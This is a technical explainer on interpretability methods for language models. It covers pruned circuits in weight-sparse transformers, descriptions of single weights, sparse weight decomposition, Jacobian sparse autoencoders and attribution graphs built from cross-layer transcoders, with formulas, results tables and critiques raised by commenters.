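- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. The circuit for the first task has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because its value nodes are active almost only on names.
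- **Nodes with new roles.** One node tells questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model.
- **Wrong generalisation.** For the two-name task, he pruned on prompts in which one name was male and the other female. A circuit can solve these by using the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite of the second. He repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of these circuits used the second name. They gave the right answer almost no probability when both names had the same gender, although the full model is right on 81% of such prompts.

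The nonsense task suggests a cause. Pruning searches through thousands of nodes for any subset with a low task loss, so it can leave out exactly the nodes whose removal pushes the output towards the desired answer. Normalisation makes this easier, because when fewer nodes write to the stream, its magnitude is smaller and the last normalisation step scales it up more. A few weak contributions can then be enough to produce the answer. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

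These results may overstate the problem for the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, though they would have taken about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter on his post was surprised, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits.

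The bracket-counting circuit also correctly predicted what the full model does on new inputs, the kind of test that the two-name circuits failed. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and their sixteenfold figure is an average over 20 tasks. Most of the circuits for those tasks have had no comparable test.

Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires that an irrelevant node's activation can be replaced with its value from any other text without affecting the result, and that activations with the same meaning are interchangeable. In early experiments, they found the first condition much harder to meet than when they used averages as the replacement values.

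Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Another commenter had seen similar problems when pruning models whose weight matrices had been split into simpler parts by parameter decomposition. The commenter suggested choosing adversarially which of the discarded nodes to remove, to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depended on a lucky combination of removals would then fail.

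### What single weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim started from individual weights rather than a task and asked when each weight matters. They sampled non-zero MLP weights from the sparse code model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

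The researchers set one weight to zero and record the tokens at which the model's predictions change most. A language model then receives the text around those tokens and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what these contexts have in common. One function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

A good description should cover the places where the weight matters and no others. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the full model and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere. Let $L_f$ be the loss when the weight is zero except where description $f$ applies, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is zero only where $f$ applies. Then

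$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},$$

and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, removing it outside the described places raises it by 0.0001, and removing it only inside them raises it by 0.0008. The recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. The researchers count a weight as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and the description applies to no more than half of all tokens.

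A description could fit one sample of text by chance, so they also tested the descriptions on new samples. The table's last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples was reliably high enough.

| Model | Text used to write the descriptions | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
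| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models do much better, and their lead grows as the test gets stricter. The best comparison is between Drori's two models, because he trained them on the same stories. The absolute rates are less certain, since they changed by up to 30 percentage points when the researchers used a different language model to write the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

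Single weights also have larger effects in the sparse models, which makes them easier to describe. The researchers say that the models keep the same order among weights with similar effects. But there is little to compare among the largest effects, because the dense models have few weights with a large effect on the loss, and Pythia-70m had none in the sample.

One neuron in the code model responds mostly to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The method found a separate description for each weight, including descriptions of one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In this case, the weights revealed more detail about the neuron than its activations did.

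Most of the descriptions refer only to the current token or its neighbours, so the method would probably miss a weight that matters only inside an open string. They also cover when a weight matters, but not what effect it has. Although the weights are static, the researchers had to run the model with and without each weight to describe it, so the method still needs data.

### Compute cost and bridges to dense models

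Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. It is hard to save computation by skipping zeros because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the circuits built for such blocks, and about 60 trillion in its other circuits. The training method also computes updates for every weight, including those at zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

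They therefore tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a pair of maps, called a bridge, before each attention and MLP block. One map turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. The training loss penalises errors in both maps. It also penalises differences between the dense model's output and the output of runs that start in one model and finish in the other.

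They tested two bridged models with four layers. In the string-closing task, they changed the sparse model's signal for the quotation mark type from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a signal for lines that should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

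With the bridges, the researchers therefore found directions that affect the dense model's output in the expected way. This does not show that the dense model uses the same circuit, because they changed one signal and looked only at the output. They call these results preliminary.

Interpretation also becomes harder with more complex tasks. Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other uses, though much less than in dense models. Some nodes carry information in the size of their activation. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so describing only when it is active would be incomplete.

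### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ of an existing model by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, chosen to solve

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW - hAB\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K .$$

$h$ is an activation vector that the matrix receives on sample text, $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts non-zero entries, and $K$ is the total allowed. The method alternates between improving $A$ with $B$ fixed and improving $B$ with $A$ fixed. Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, a unit that reads from three neurons and writes to two stream channels has five edges. The units have no thresholds, so each one connects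 its inputs to its outputs with the same weights for every activation vector.

They first replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. Their method needed a few thousand tokens of text to reach a low error, while transcoders and a parameter-decomposition method needed about a million. They then compared circuits on four tasks, using only replacements with almost the same loss. Their circuits needed fewer edges than the others to reach the same performance. They found the same pattern when they replaced one matrix in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B.

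The edge count favours their method because transcoder features have dense encoder and decoder vectors, so each feature adds hundreds or thousands of edges. Even a short list of edges may explain little, because the edges lead to the model's original neurons and stream channels, which are hard to interpret.

The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small. They kept 26.77 million non-zero weights and then adjusted their values without adding connections, which lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. They trained another model from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights, using the method of Gao and colleagues, and its loss was 3.45. That training used 2.9 billion tokens of text, while the decomposition used 20.6 million.

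This is a large reduction, but nearly a third of the original number of weights remain, compared with 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The researchers also trained their comparison model without the limit on activations. The experiment therefore does not test whether a decomposition could match sparse training at the densities that produced the most readable circuits.

Yan and colleagues also pick the units in a circuit by their attributions on task prompts, so the circuits still depend on task data. In one experiment, they started with the weights, looking for pairs of query and key units with a strong static interaction. They then ran the best candidates on prompts and removed the query unit. In one case, this moved much of a head's attention to the first token, which confirmed that the unit mattered on those prompts.

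### Masking virtual weights during training

The methods so far make stored weights sparse, but two sparse matrices can have a dense product, so the virtual weights between units may still be dense. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori makes the virtual weights themselves sparse. If $W^{u}_{\text{dec}}$ holds the decoder vectors of an earlier layer's features and $W^{d}_{\text{enc}}$ the encoder vectors of a later layer's, the masked weights are

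$$\tilde V = M \odot \left(W^{d}_{\text{enc}}\,W^{u}_{\text{dec}}\right),$$

where $M$ is a table of ones and zeros with an entry for each pair of features, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. An entry of zero removes the connection on every input. Each entry of $M$ comes from a trainable number, which the method rounds to one or zero when it runs the model but treats as continuous when it computes slopes. A penalty pushes the entries towards zero.

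Each training step runs the features in two ways. In the ordinary run, they take the original model's activations as input. In the masked run, each feature receives input only from the earlier features that the mask allows, apart from a direct contribution from the input to the first layer. Training on the masked run alone could produce features that reach the right outputs through a different mechanism than the original model uses, and errors in early layers would disrupt later ones. The loss therefore includes the error of both runs and a term that keeps the masked run close to the ordinary one.

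In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson removed virtual weights after the features were final. With Drori's method, the features can adapt to having fewer connections. The mask can also keep negative weights, so a feature that prevents another from activating can stay connected to it. But the masked model still takes its attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original, so the mask does not simplify how the model computes attention patterns.

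Memory is another obstacle. Drori's experiments use 4,096 features per layer, so the mask between two layers has about 17 million entries. A million features per layer would require a trillion entries. Drori suggests first finding about a thousand likely connections per feature and training the mask only on those.

Drori examined a version in which the typical feature had about 100 connections. One feature responds to biographies, especially the parts about education, and its connections lead back to features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Another responds to tokens that follow the letter "y", but one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for tokens that follow words like "digital" and "visual". He doubts that these connections reveal much more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs would, but he had not made that comparison.

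## Jacobian sparse autoencoders: sparse derivatives on each input

Drori's masks connect two features on every input or on none, and need a table entry for every pair of features. Farnik and colleagues introduced the Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) in February 2025 to get a weaker kind of sparsity, in which each MLP output feature depends on only a few input features on any given token, and those few can differ between tokens.

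Jacobian sparse autoencoders have the same motivation as sparse weights. Farnik and colleagues compare a Python function that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000, which would be nearly impossible to reason about even if every argument had a clear meaning. They train on ordinary text, so a researcher doesn't have to start by choosing a task, which Gao and colleagues did to find their circuits.

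### Two autoencoders around one MLP

The method trains two SAEs together, one on the vectors $x$ that enter an MLP and one on the vectors $y$ that leave it. Both are TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest feature activations at each token and set the rest to zero. Because $k$ fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no penalty on activations.

Let $s$ be the list of feature activations in the input SAE and $t$ the list in the output SAE. The function from one to the other is

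$$t = F(s), \qquad F = \text{Enc}_y \circ \text{MLP} \circ \text{Dec}_x \circ \tau_k .$$

From right to left, $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries of $s$, the input SAE's decoder turns them into a vector, the MLP processes that vector, and the output SAE's encoder computes the features of the result. Applying $\tau_k$ does not change $s$, but it makes the derivatives for inactive features zero, as in the earlier worked example.

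The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|J_{ij}\right| , \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial t_i}{\partial s_j} .$$

The first two terms are the squared errors of the two SAEs. The third is an L1 penalty (a sum of absolute values) on the Jacobian of $F$. At most $k^2$ derivatives can be non-zero, so dividing by $k^2$ makes the penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the average absolute value of the derivatives between active features. With $\lambda = 0$, the method trains two ordinary SAEs.

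An L1 penalty pushes on a derivative of 0.01 as hard as on a derivative of 1, so training tends to eliminate many small derivatives and keep a few large ones. The language model stays fixed, so training can lower the penalty only by choosing different features. In a 2025 post of the same title, Farnik reports that the group tried about a dozen other penalties. One called SCAD, which stops growing once a derivative is large, did slightly better, but they kept L1 for simplicity.

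The first design for Jacobian SAEs passed the input SAE's reconstruction through the MLP and trained the output SAE on the result. Every change in the input SAE therefore altered the output SAE's training data, and early in training the output SAE had nothing meaningful to learn from. The revised design trained the output SAE on the MLP's real outputs, which made training more stable and kept both SAEs closer to the original model.

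### From a trillion derivatives to 1,024 per token

With 32,000 features in each SAE, the Jacobian for one token has about a billion entries. Farnik and colleagues give 1,000 tokens as a typical training batch, so computing the Jacobians directly would produce about a trillion entries at every step.

Only the Jacobian entries between active features can be non-zero. With $k = 32$, that leaves 1,024 entries per token and about a million for the batch.

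The sum over neurons given earlier for a single entry becomes a product of matrices for all of them at once. Let $D$ be the input SAE's decoder matrix, with one column per feature, and $E$ the output SAE's encoder matrix, with one row per feature. The MLP computes $z = W_1\hat x + b_1$ and then $y = W_2\,\phi(z) + b_2$. Each step of $F$ contributes one factor:

1. The derivative of $\tau_k$ is 1 for the $k$ active input features and 0 for the others, so only $k$ columns of $D$ remain. Call them $D_{\text{act}}$.
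2. The MLP's first matrix contributes $W_1$.
3. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so it contributes a diagonal matrix with the slopes $\phi'(z_n)$ on the diagonal.
4. The MLP's second matrix contributes $W_2$.
5. The output encoder contributes $E$, and its own TopK step leaves only the $k$ rows for active output features, $E_{\text{act}}$.

The biases drop out because they are constants. Multiplying the factors gives

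$$J_{\text{act}} = \left(E_{\text{act}}W_2\right)\,\text{diag}\!\left(\phi'(z)\right)\,\left(W_1 D_{\text{act}}\right) .$$

If the MLP has $m$ neurons, the three parts have sizes $k \times m$, $m \times m$ and $m \times k$, and the product is $k \times k$. Multiplying by the diagonal matrix only rescales each neuron's row, so the whole calculation takes three matrix multiplications. Standard software for computing derivatives would need a separate backward pass for each of the $k$ output features.

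Farnik and colleagues timed the training of JSAE pairs and single ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70m, with ten runs of each and 100 million tokens per run. A JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average and an ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds only about 6 minutes.

### Sparsity and what it costs

The main experiments use layer 15 of Pythia-410m, with $k = 32$, 64 features per residual stream dimension, and 300 million training tokens. The researchers then measured the Jacobian on 10 million tokens of other text and calculated what share of the 1,024 possible entries per token exceeded various small thresholds. JSAEs had far fewer entries above each threshold than ordinary SAEs. Smaller Pythia models gave the same qualitative result.

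The results depend on $\lambda$. At low values, the SAEs behave like ordinary ones. Above 1, they reconstruct the activations worse, and the language model's loss rises more when the reconstructions replace the real activations. At intermediate values, the Jacobian is much sparser and the loss only slightly worse. The researchers put the best value at about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and about 1 for Pythia-70m. Nearly all the damage at high values occurs in the output SAE, and the researchers don't explain why. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the middle layers also did worse than the early and late ones, and the researchers suspect that each layer needs its own value.

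Farnik and colleagues checked whether the features were still interpretable by testing how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where it is active, much as Paulo and colleagues did for transcoders. JSAE features scored about the same as ordinary SAE features in every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410m. One reader of the post wrote that the paper would be more compelling with a clear improvement on some measure of interpretability or a striking example, and Farnik agreed.

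### What the strongest connections link

Farnik and colleagues also published text examples for five of the feature pairs with the largest average derivatives. In one pair from Pythia-410m, with a derivative of about 0.4, both features respond to tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". In other pairs, both features respond to "non-", to parts of German names, or to text about food service.

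In all five pairs, the source and the target respond to much the same thing. An MLP may well strengthen some features already in the stream, but such pairs show little about how it combines several features into a new one. The researchers call the problem of interpreting pairs "very subtle and complex" and leave it to future work.

The remaining pair does have a large derivative and a small contribution. Its target responds to "there" and to words such as "may" or "would" that follow it, while its source responds strongly to those following words but only weakly to "there". In the phrase "there was nothing else", the derivative reaches 0.33, but the source's activation never exceeds 0.57, while the target's reaches 4.7. The source's attribution is therefore at most 0.33 × 0.57, or about 0.19, which is 4% of the target's peak. The training penalty depends only on the derivative, so it would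 be the same if the source were thirty times as active.

### The control with random weights

Sparse Jacobians could come from the SAEs' training rather than from anything the language model learned. To test this, Farnik and colleagues reset a Pythia model's weights to random values and repeated the experiment. The test is useful because three of them had earlier found, with Heap, that ordinary SAEs get about the same interpretability scores on random transformers as on trained ones.

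The trained model had the sparser Jacobian with both ordinary SAEs and JSAEs, and the improvement from using JSAEs was also larger in that model. The researchers take this as evidence that JSAEs pick up structure that the model learned.

A commenter on the post pointed out that a trained model's Jacobian could look sparser than a random model's even if training had only halved the MLP's output. Every derivative would halve too, so an entry of 0.015 would become 0.0075 and drop below a threshold of 0.01. The group's comparison of norms does not rule this out, because it concerned the effect of their penalty, not the difference between trained and random models. Farnik replied that dividing by a norm that depends mostly on the largest entries would be a better correction, and that the group should report more data on this comparison.

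The same commenter raised a harder problem. If we stretch all of a model's activations threefold along the direction of one output feature and train new SAEs, that feature's activations and derivatives become three times as large, even though the model does essentially the same computation. Resetting each decoder vector to length 1 doesn't help, because the change is in the activations, not the SAE. This problem affects every sparsity measure mentioned so far, and the commenter had no alternative to offer.

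In a part of the post that she marks as speculative, Farnik argues that interpretability is almost certainly doomed unless models can be described in a way that makes the connections between their parts sparse, and that the paper finds such a description for MLPs. The evidence supports this only for the connections on one token at a time, and understanding the whole MLP would require more.

### The objection that derivatives are local

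A derivative describes only the effect of small changes, so a sparse Jacobian might miss many real dependencies. Farnik and colleagues respond that $F$ is close to linear along the directions that matter, so its derivative also approximates the effect of larger changes along them.

They tested this one pair of features at a time. They held all the other input features at their values on some token, varied a single input feature, and recorded the output feature. They varied the input feature from zero to 5, or to one above its actual activation if that was higher. In a sample of 10,000 such relations, 88% were linear and 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is flat at zero up to some point and then jumps to a straight line. Most of the other 2% curved gently. Relations were linear more often with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to favour features on which the MLP acts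 in a simpler way.

In the second test, described earlier, the derivative predicted the effect of subtracting 1 from the input feature almost exactly in 97.7% of pairs.

The output SAE's TopK step can explain most of the misses, in which the derivative is near zero but the change is large. Suppose an output feature has a value of 1.20 before that step, and a feature needs at least 1.19 to make the top 32. The output feature's derivative with respect to some input feature is 0.02, so subtracting 1 from that input lowers the output feature to 1.18. If the other values stay the same, the output feature falls out of the top 32 and its activation drops from 1.20 to 0, while the derivative predicts a drop of only 0.02. The Jacobian formula does not capture this drop because it treats the set of active features as fixed.

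In a sample of 10,000 pairs from Pythia-70m, 97.5% followed the prediction, 2.1% were misses of this kind, and 0.4% were other outliers.

These percentages are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but they probably overstate slightly how well the derivative predicts effects. Most derivatives in a JSAE are tiny, so predicting almost no effect is correct for most pairs. The wrong predictions matter more, because most of them would be real effects that the Jacobian shows as close to zero. On a token with 1,024 active pairs, 2.3% is about 24 pairs. Whether that is a small number depends on how many strong connections the token has, and the method is designed to keep those few.

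### Why sparse Jacobians can add up to dense connections

A function can be linear in one feature, with the others held fixed, and still have a different derivative with respect to that feature on different inputs. For example, if $f(a, b) = ab$ and $b$ is fixed, $f$ is linear in $a$ with slope $b$. The slope is 0 on an input where $b = 0$ and 5 on an input where $b = 5$. Testing $a$ separately on each input would show a linear relation both times.

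An MLP can behave in the same way. Suppose a ReLU neuron's total input is $0.1a + 3b - 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are two input features, and $a$ ranges from 0 to 5. If $b = 0$, the total never rises above −0.5, so the neuron stays off and the slope with respect to $a$ is 0. If $b = 1$, the total is at least 2, so the neuron stays on and the slope is 0.1 times the neuron's output weight. The relation is linear in both cases because changing $a$ alone never switches the neuron on or off, and $b$ determines which line applies. In the matrix formula, $b$ acts through the slopes $\phi'(z)$, which depend on all the active features.

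Farnik and colleagues published statistics that give some idea of how much this matters. For each pair of features that were active together somewhere in a sample of web text, they computed the average size of the derivative and its spread across tokens. The table gives the median over pairs.

| Model and layer | Tokens on which the pair is active | Average size of the derivative | Standard deviation of the derivative |
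|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 6 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 |

The typical spread in a connection's strength across tokens is between a quarter and two fifths of its typical size. Connections therefore vary, but far less than if they were strong on one token and absent on the next. This estimate is rough because it compares two medians, and half of the pairs occurred on only a handful of tokens.

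The larger source of density is probably that different tokens have different active features. Suppose that on every token where an output feature is active, it depends strongly on 3 of the 32 active input features. Over 1,000 such tokens, these could be the same 3 features each time or up to 3,000 different ones. The Jacobian's sparsity on each token and the JSAE loss are the same in both cases, but in the second, someone who wants to know what activates the output feature in general has up to 3,000 connections to examine.

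In the appendix to *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori calls the JSAE's sparsity "weak" because on each token a few Jacobian entries are much larger than the rest, but the rest are not zero. He notes that the large entries may come from different input features on each token. His own notion of sparsity gives each feature one fixed set of sources, but he does not claim that it is the right one and says that both seem useful.

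To draw a circuit from a JSAE, a researcher has to choose how small a derivative must be to count as zero, and the circuit changes with that choice. No threshold is needed when the zeros are exact.

### Whether transcoders answer the same question

Transcoders also aim to make MLPs readable, but Farnik and colleagues argue that transcoders and JSAEs solve "radically different problems". In their account, a researcher can learn from a transcoder feature that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, and from a JSAE which few input features the MLP used to compute a given output feature. They believe that no meaningful quantitative comparison is possible without much better automatic methods for evaluating MLP circuits.

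Nikita Balagansky disagreed in a comment on the post. He thought both methods address the same problem, finding interpretable circuits, and wanted to see how the circuits differ.

A JSAE keeps the original MLP between its features, so the derivatives describe the model's own layer, apart from the SAEs' reconstruction errors. However, a researcher has to compute the connections again for every token. A transcoder's connections to features in other layers are fixed weights, but they belong to a replacement for the MLP. Balagansky's request still seems reasonable. Researchers could pick a task, keep a growing number of features and connections from each method, and compare how quickly the model's performance recovers, much as Dunefsky and colleagues did for transcoder features and neurons.

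### One layer, one kind of MLP

The original JSAEs cover a single MLP. They leave out attention and do not link one layer's features to the next layer's, so they cannot trace a circuit from the prompt to the output. The efficient implementation also relies on TopK, which guarantees a $k \times k$ table for every token. If the activation function let the number of active features vary, the tables would differ in size, and one would have to decide how to spread the penalty over the tokens.

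The formula also applies only to MLPs like those in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the stream, usually after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to gated MLPs to be fairly easy, and the derivative is easy to write down, but the linearity results may not carry over as easily. If a feature enters both sums, the product contains the square of its activation, so the response can curve even when the other features stay fixed. A commenter on the post pointed to evidence that transcoders do worse on gated MLPs and wondered whether JSAEs would too.

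An independent group took the method a little further. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, wanted derivatives for a whole MLP block, which includes the normalisation before the MLP and the direct path around it through the residual stream. Ordinary normalisation makes every coordinate depend on every other, which rules out a cheap formula. They replaced it with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, a scaled tanh, and fine-tuned their model to work with it. Writing $h$ for that function, the Jacobian of the block is

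$$J_{\text{act}} = E_{\text{act}}D_{\text{act}} + E_{\text{act}}W_2\,\text{diag}\!\left(\phi'(z)\right)W_1\,\text{diag}\!\left(h'(\hat x)\right)D_{\text{act}} .$$

The first term is a table of virtual weights, which are the same on every token. Each derivative in a block is one of these weights plus a correction from the second term, which depends on the context.

### An independent test

Fillingham and colleagues also built a benchmark for the connections between two SAEs. They rank the connections by average importance over many samples, using an attribution method that adds up derivatives along a path from zero to the actual activation. They keep only the top $n$ connections, run the model, and measure how far its predictions move from the original ones. The score is the area under the curve of this change across many values of $n$, so a lower score means that fewer connections are enough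 to stay close to the original predictions.

They compared JSAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs on a transformer with four layers and 216,000 parameters, trained to predict characters in Shakespeare.

| MLP layer | Reduction in score from using JSAEs |
|---|---|
| 0 | −602% |
| 1 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | −14.1% |
| All layers together | 8.5% |

JSAEs helped in the two middle layers and hurt in the first and last. The huge figure for layer 0 matters little, because the scores there are tiny in absolute terms and the researchers attribute it to a badly tuned penalty. The overall gain of 8.5% is still modest given how much JSAEs reduced large derivatives in Farnik and colleagues' results, especially since the benchmark team tuned the penalty for this score.

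Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark keeps the same $n$ connections on every token, whereas the JSAE penalty encourages few strong connections on each token separately. If the strong connections change from token to token, a fixed list has to be long to include them all. The result fits this explanation but does not establish it, because the model is very small and the score also counts the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which a Jacobian penalty can make worse.

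The team could not train JSAEs effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes attention. One likely obstacle is that attention lets an output feature depend on input features at every earlier token. With 100 tokens to read from, the table would have 100 × 1,024 entries, and the short formula for a single MLP would no longer apply.

Their own alternative, called a staircase SAE, avoids derivatives. The SAE at each layer reuses the features of all earlier layers and adds some new ones, so a feature that merely passes through a layer can stay one feature and does not need connections to several near-copies. Across transformer blocks, this lowered the score relative to the number of possible connections by 63%, but the absolute score got 29% worse. The relative score favours staircase SAEs because their larger dictionaries have more possible connections. On GPT-2 small, the relative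 score improved by 39%, but they did not test JSAEs there.

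## Attribution graphs: the few edges that matter on one prompt

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that, unlike a Jacobian SAE, traces a computation all the way from the prompt to the answer, one prompt at a time. It produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly the features active on the prompt and whose edges are their contributions to one another. Training does not make these edges sparse, so the researchers compute all of them and then discard the ones that matter least for the model's answer.

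### Cross-layer transcoders

The method starts by replacing the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, like an ordinary transcoder feature, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at its own layer and at every later layer. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

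where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i\right) ,$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined into one long vector. The tanh function rises steadily for small values and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

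Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) shorten the paths in attribution graphs. Models often write the same information into the residual stream at several layers in a row, and ordinary transcoders use a separate feature for each of these layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

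The researchers trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the research model, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7%. The researchers estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

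### A replacement model that holds for one prompt

Substituting the CLT for every MLP gives a "replacement model". The researchers tested how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. They used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the score. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two agreed on 50% of the prompts. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, so small errors can build up.

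The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, so it cannot explain the original's answers. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation scales and the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's estimate. The local model uses the recorded attention patterns and scales, and adds the differences as constants.

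On that prompt, the local replacement model is guaranteed to produce exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The researchers compare it to approximating a curve with a straight line that agrees with it at one point but may diverge further away. To test whether the mechanisms match, they have to change both models and compare the effects.

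### Why the edges into a feature add up to its input

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error at each layer and position, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\,\ell} .$$

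Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps a vector at the source's position after layer $\ell$ to the place where the target reads. As before, it sums the routes through the stream and attention heads, with the recorded attention shares and normalisation scales held fixed. When the source is an embedding or an error, its vector replaces $a_s d_s^{\,\ell}$.

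The target's pre-activation $h_t$ is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The proof takes four steps:

1. The pre-activation is the dot product of $e_t$ with the stream, and the stream is the sum of the token's embedding, the earlier MLP outputs and the earlier attention outputs.
2. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is exactly the sum of the active features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its activation, plus the recorded error.
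3. With the attention shares fixed, each attention output is a fixed linear function of the stream at an earlier layer, which is again a sum of the same kind. Substituting that sum for the stream, and repeating this down to the first layer, removes all the attention outputs.
4. What remains is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and errors, each multiplied by a fixed matrix. Taking the dot product with $e_t$ gives one term for each source, and these terms are the edges.

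For example, suppose a target receives input from four sources. A feature at the same position has activation 4 and weight 0.5, so its edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature at an earlier position has activation 5 and a fixed weight of 0.6, and it acts through an attention head with a share of 0.8, so its edge is 0.8 × 5 × 0.6 = 2.4. The token's embedding contributes 0.3, and an error term contributes −0.2. The target's pre-activation is the sum of these four edges, 4.5.

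The third step works only if the attention shares are held fixed. The shares also depend on the features, so if they could vary, the sum would contain products of several activations, which can't be assigned to any single source.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, the researchers start at the output and expand only the nodes that seem most influential. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) stops at 7,500 feature nodes by default.

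### Pruning

The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers prune it in two stages, first the nodes and then the edges.

1. They replace each edge with its absolute value and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Call the resulting table $A$.
2. They add up the influence along paths of every length, $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. A node's influence on the answer is its entry in $B$ for each logit, averaged according to the logits' probabilities.
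3. They sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top until they account for 80% of the total.
4. They repeat the calculation on the remaining nodes, score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the edges that account for 98% of the total score.

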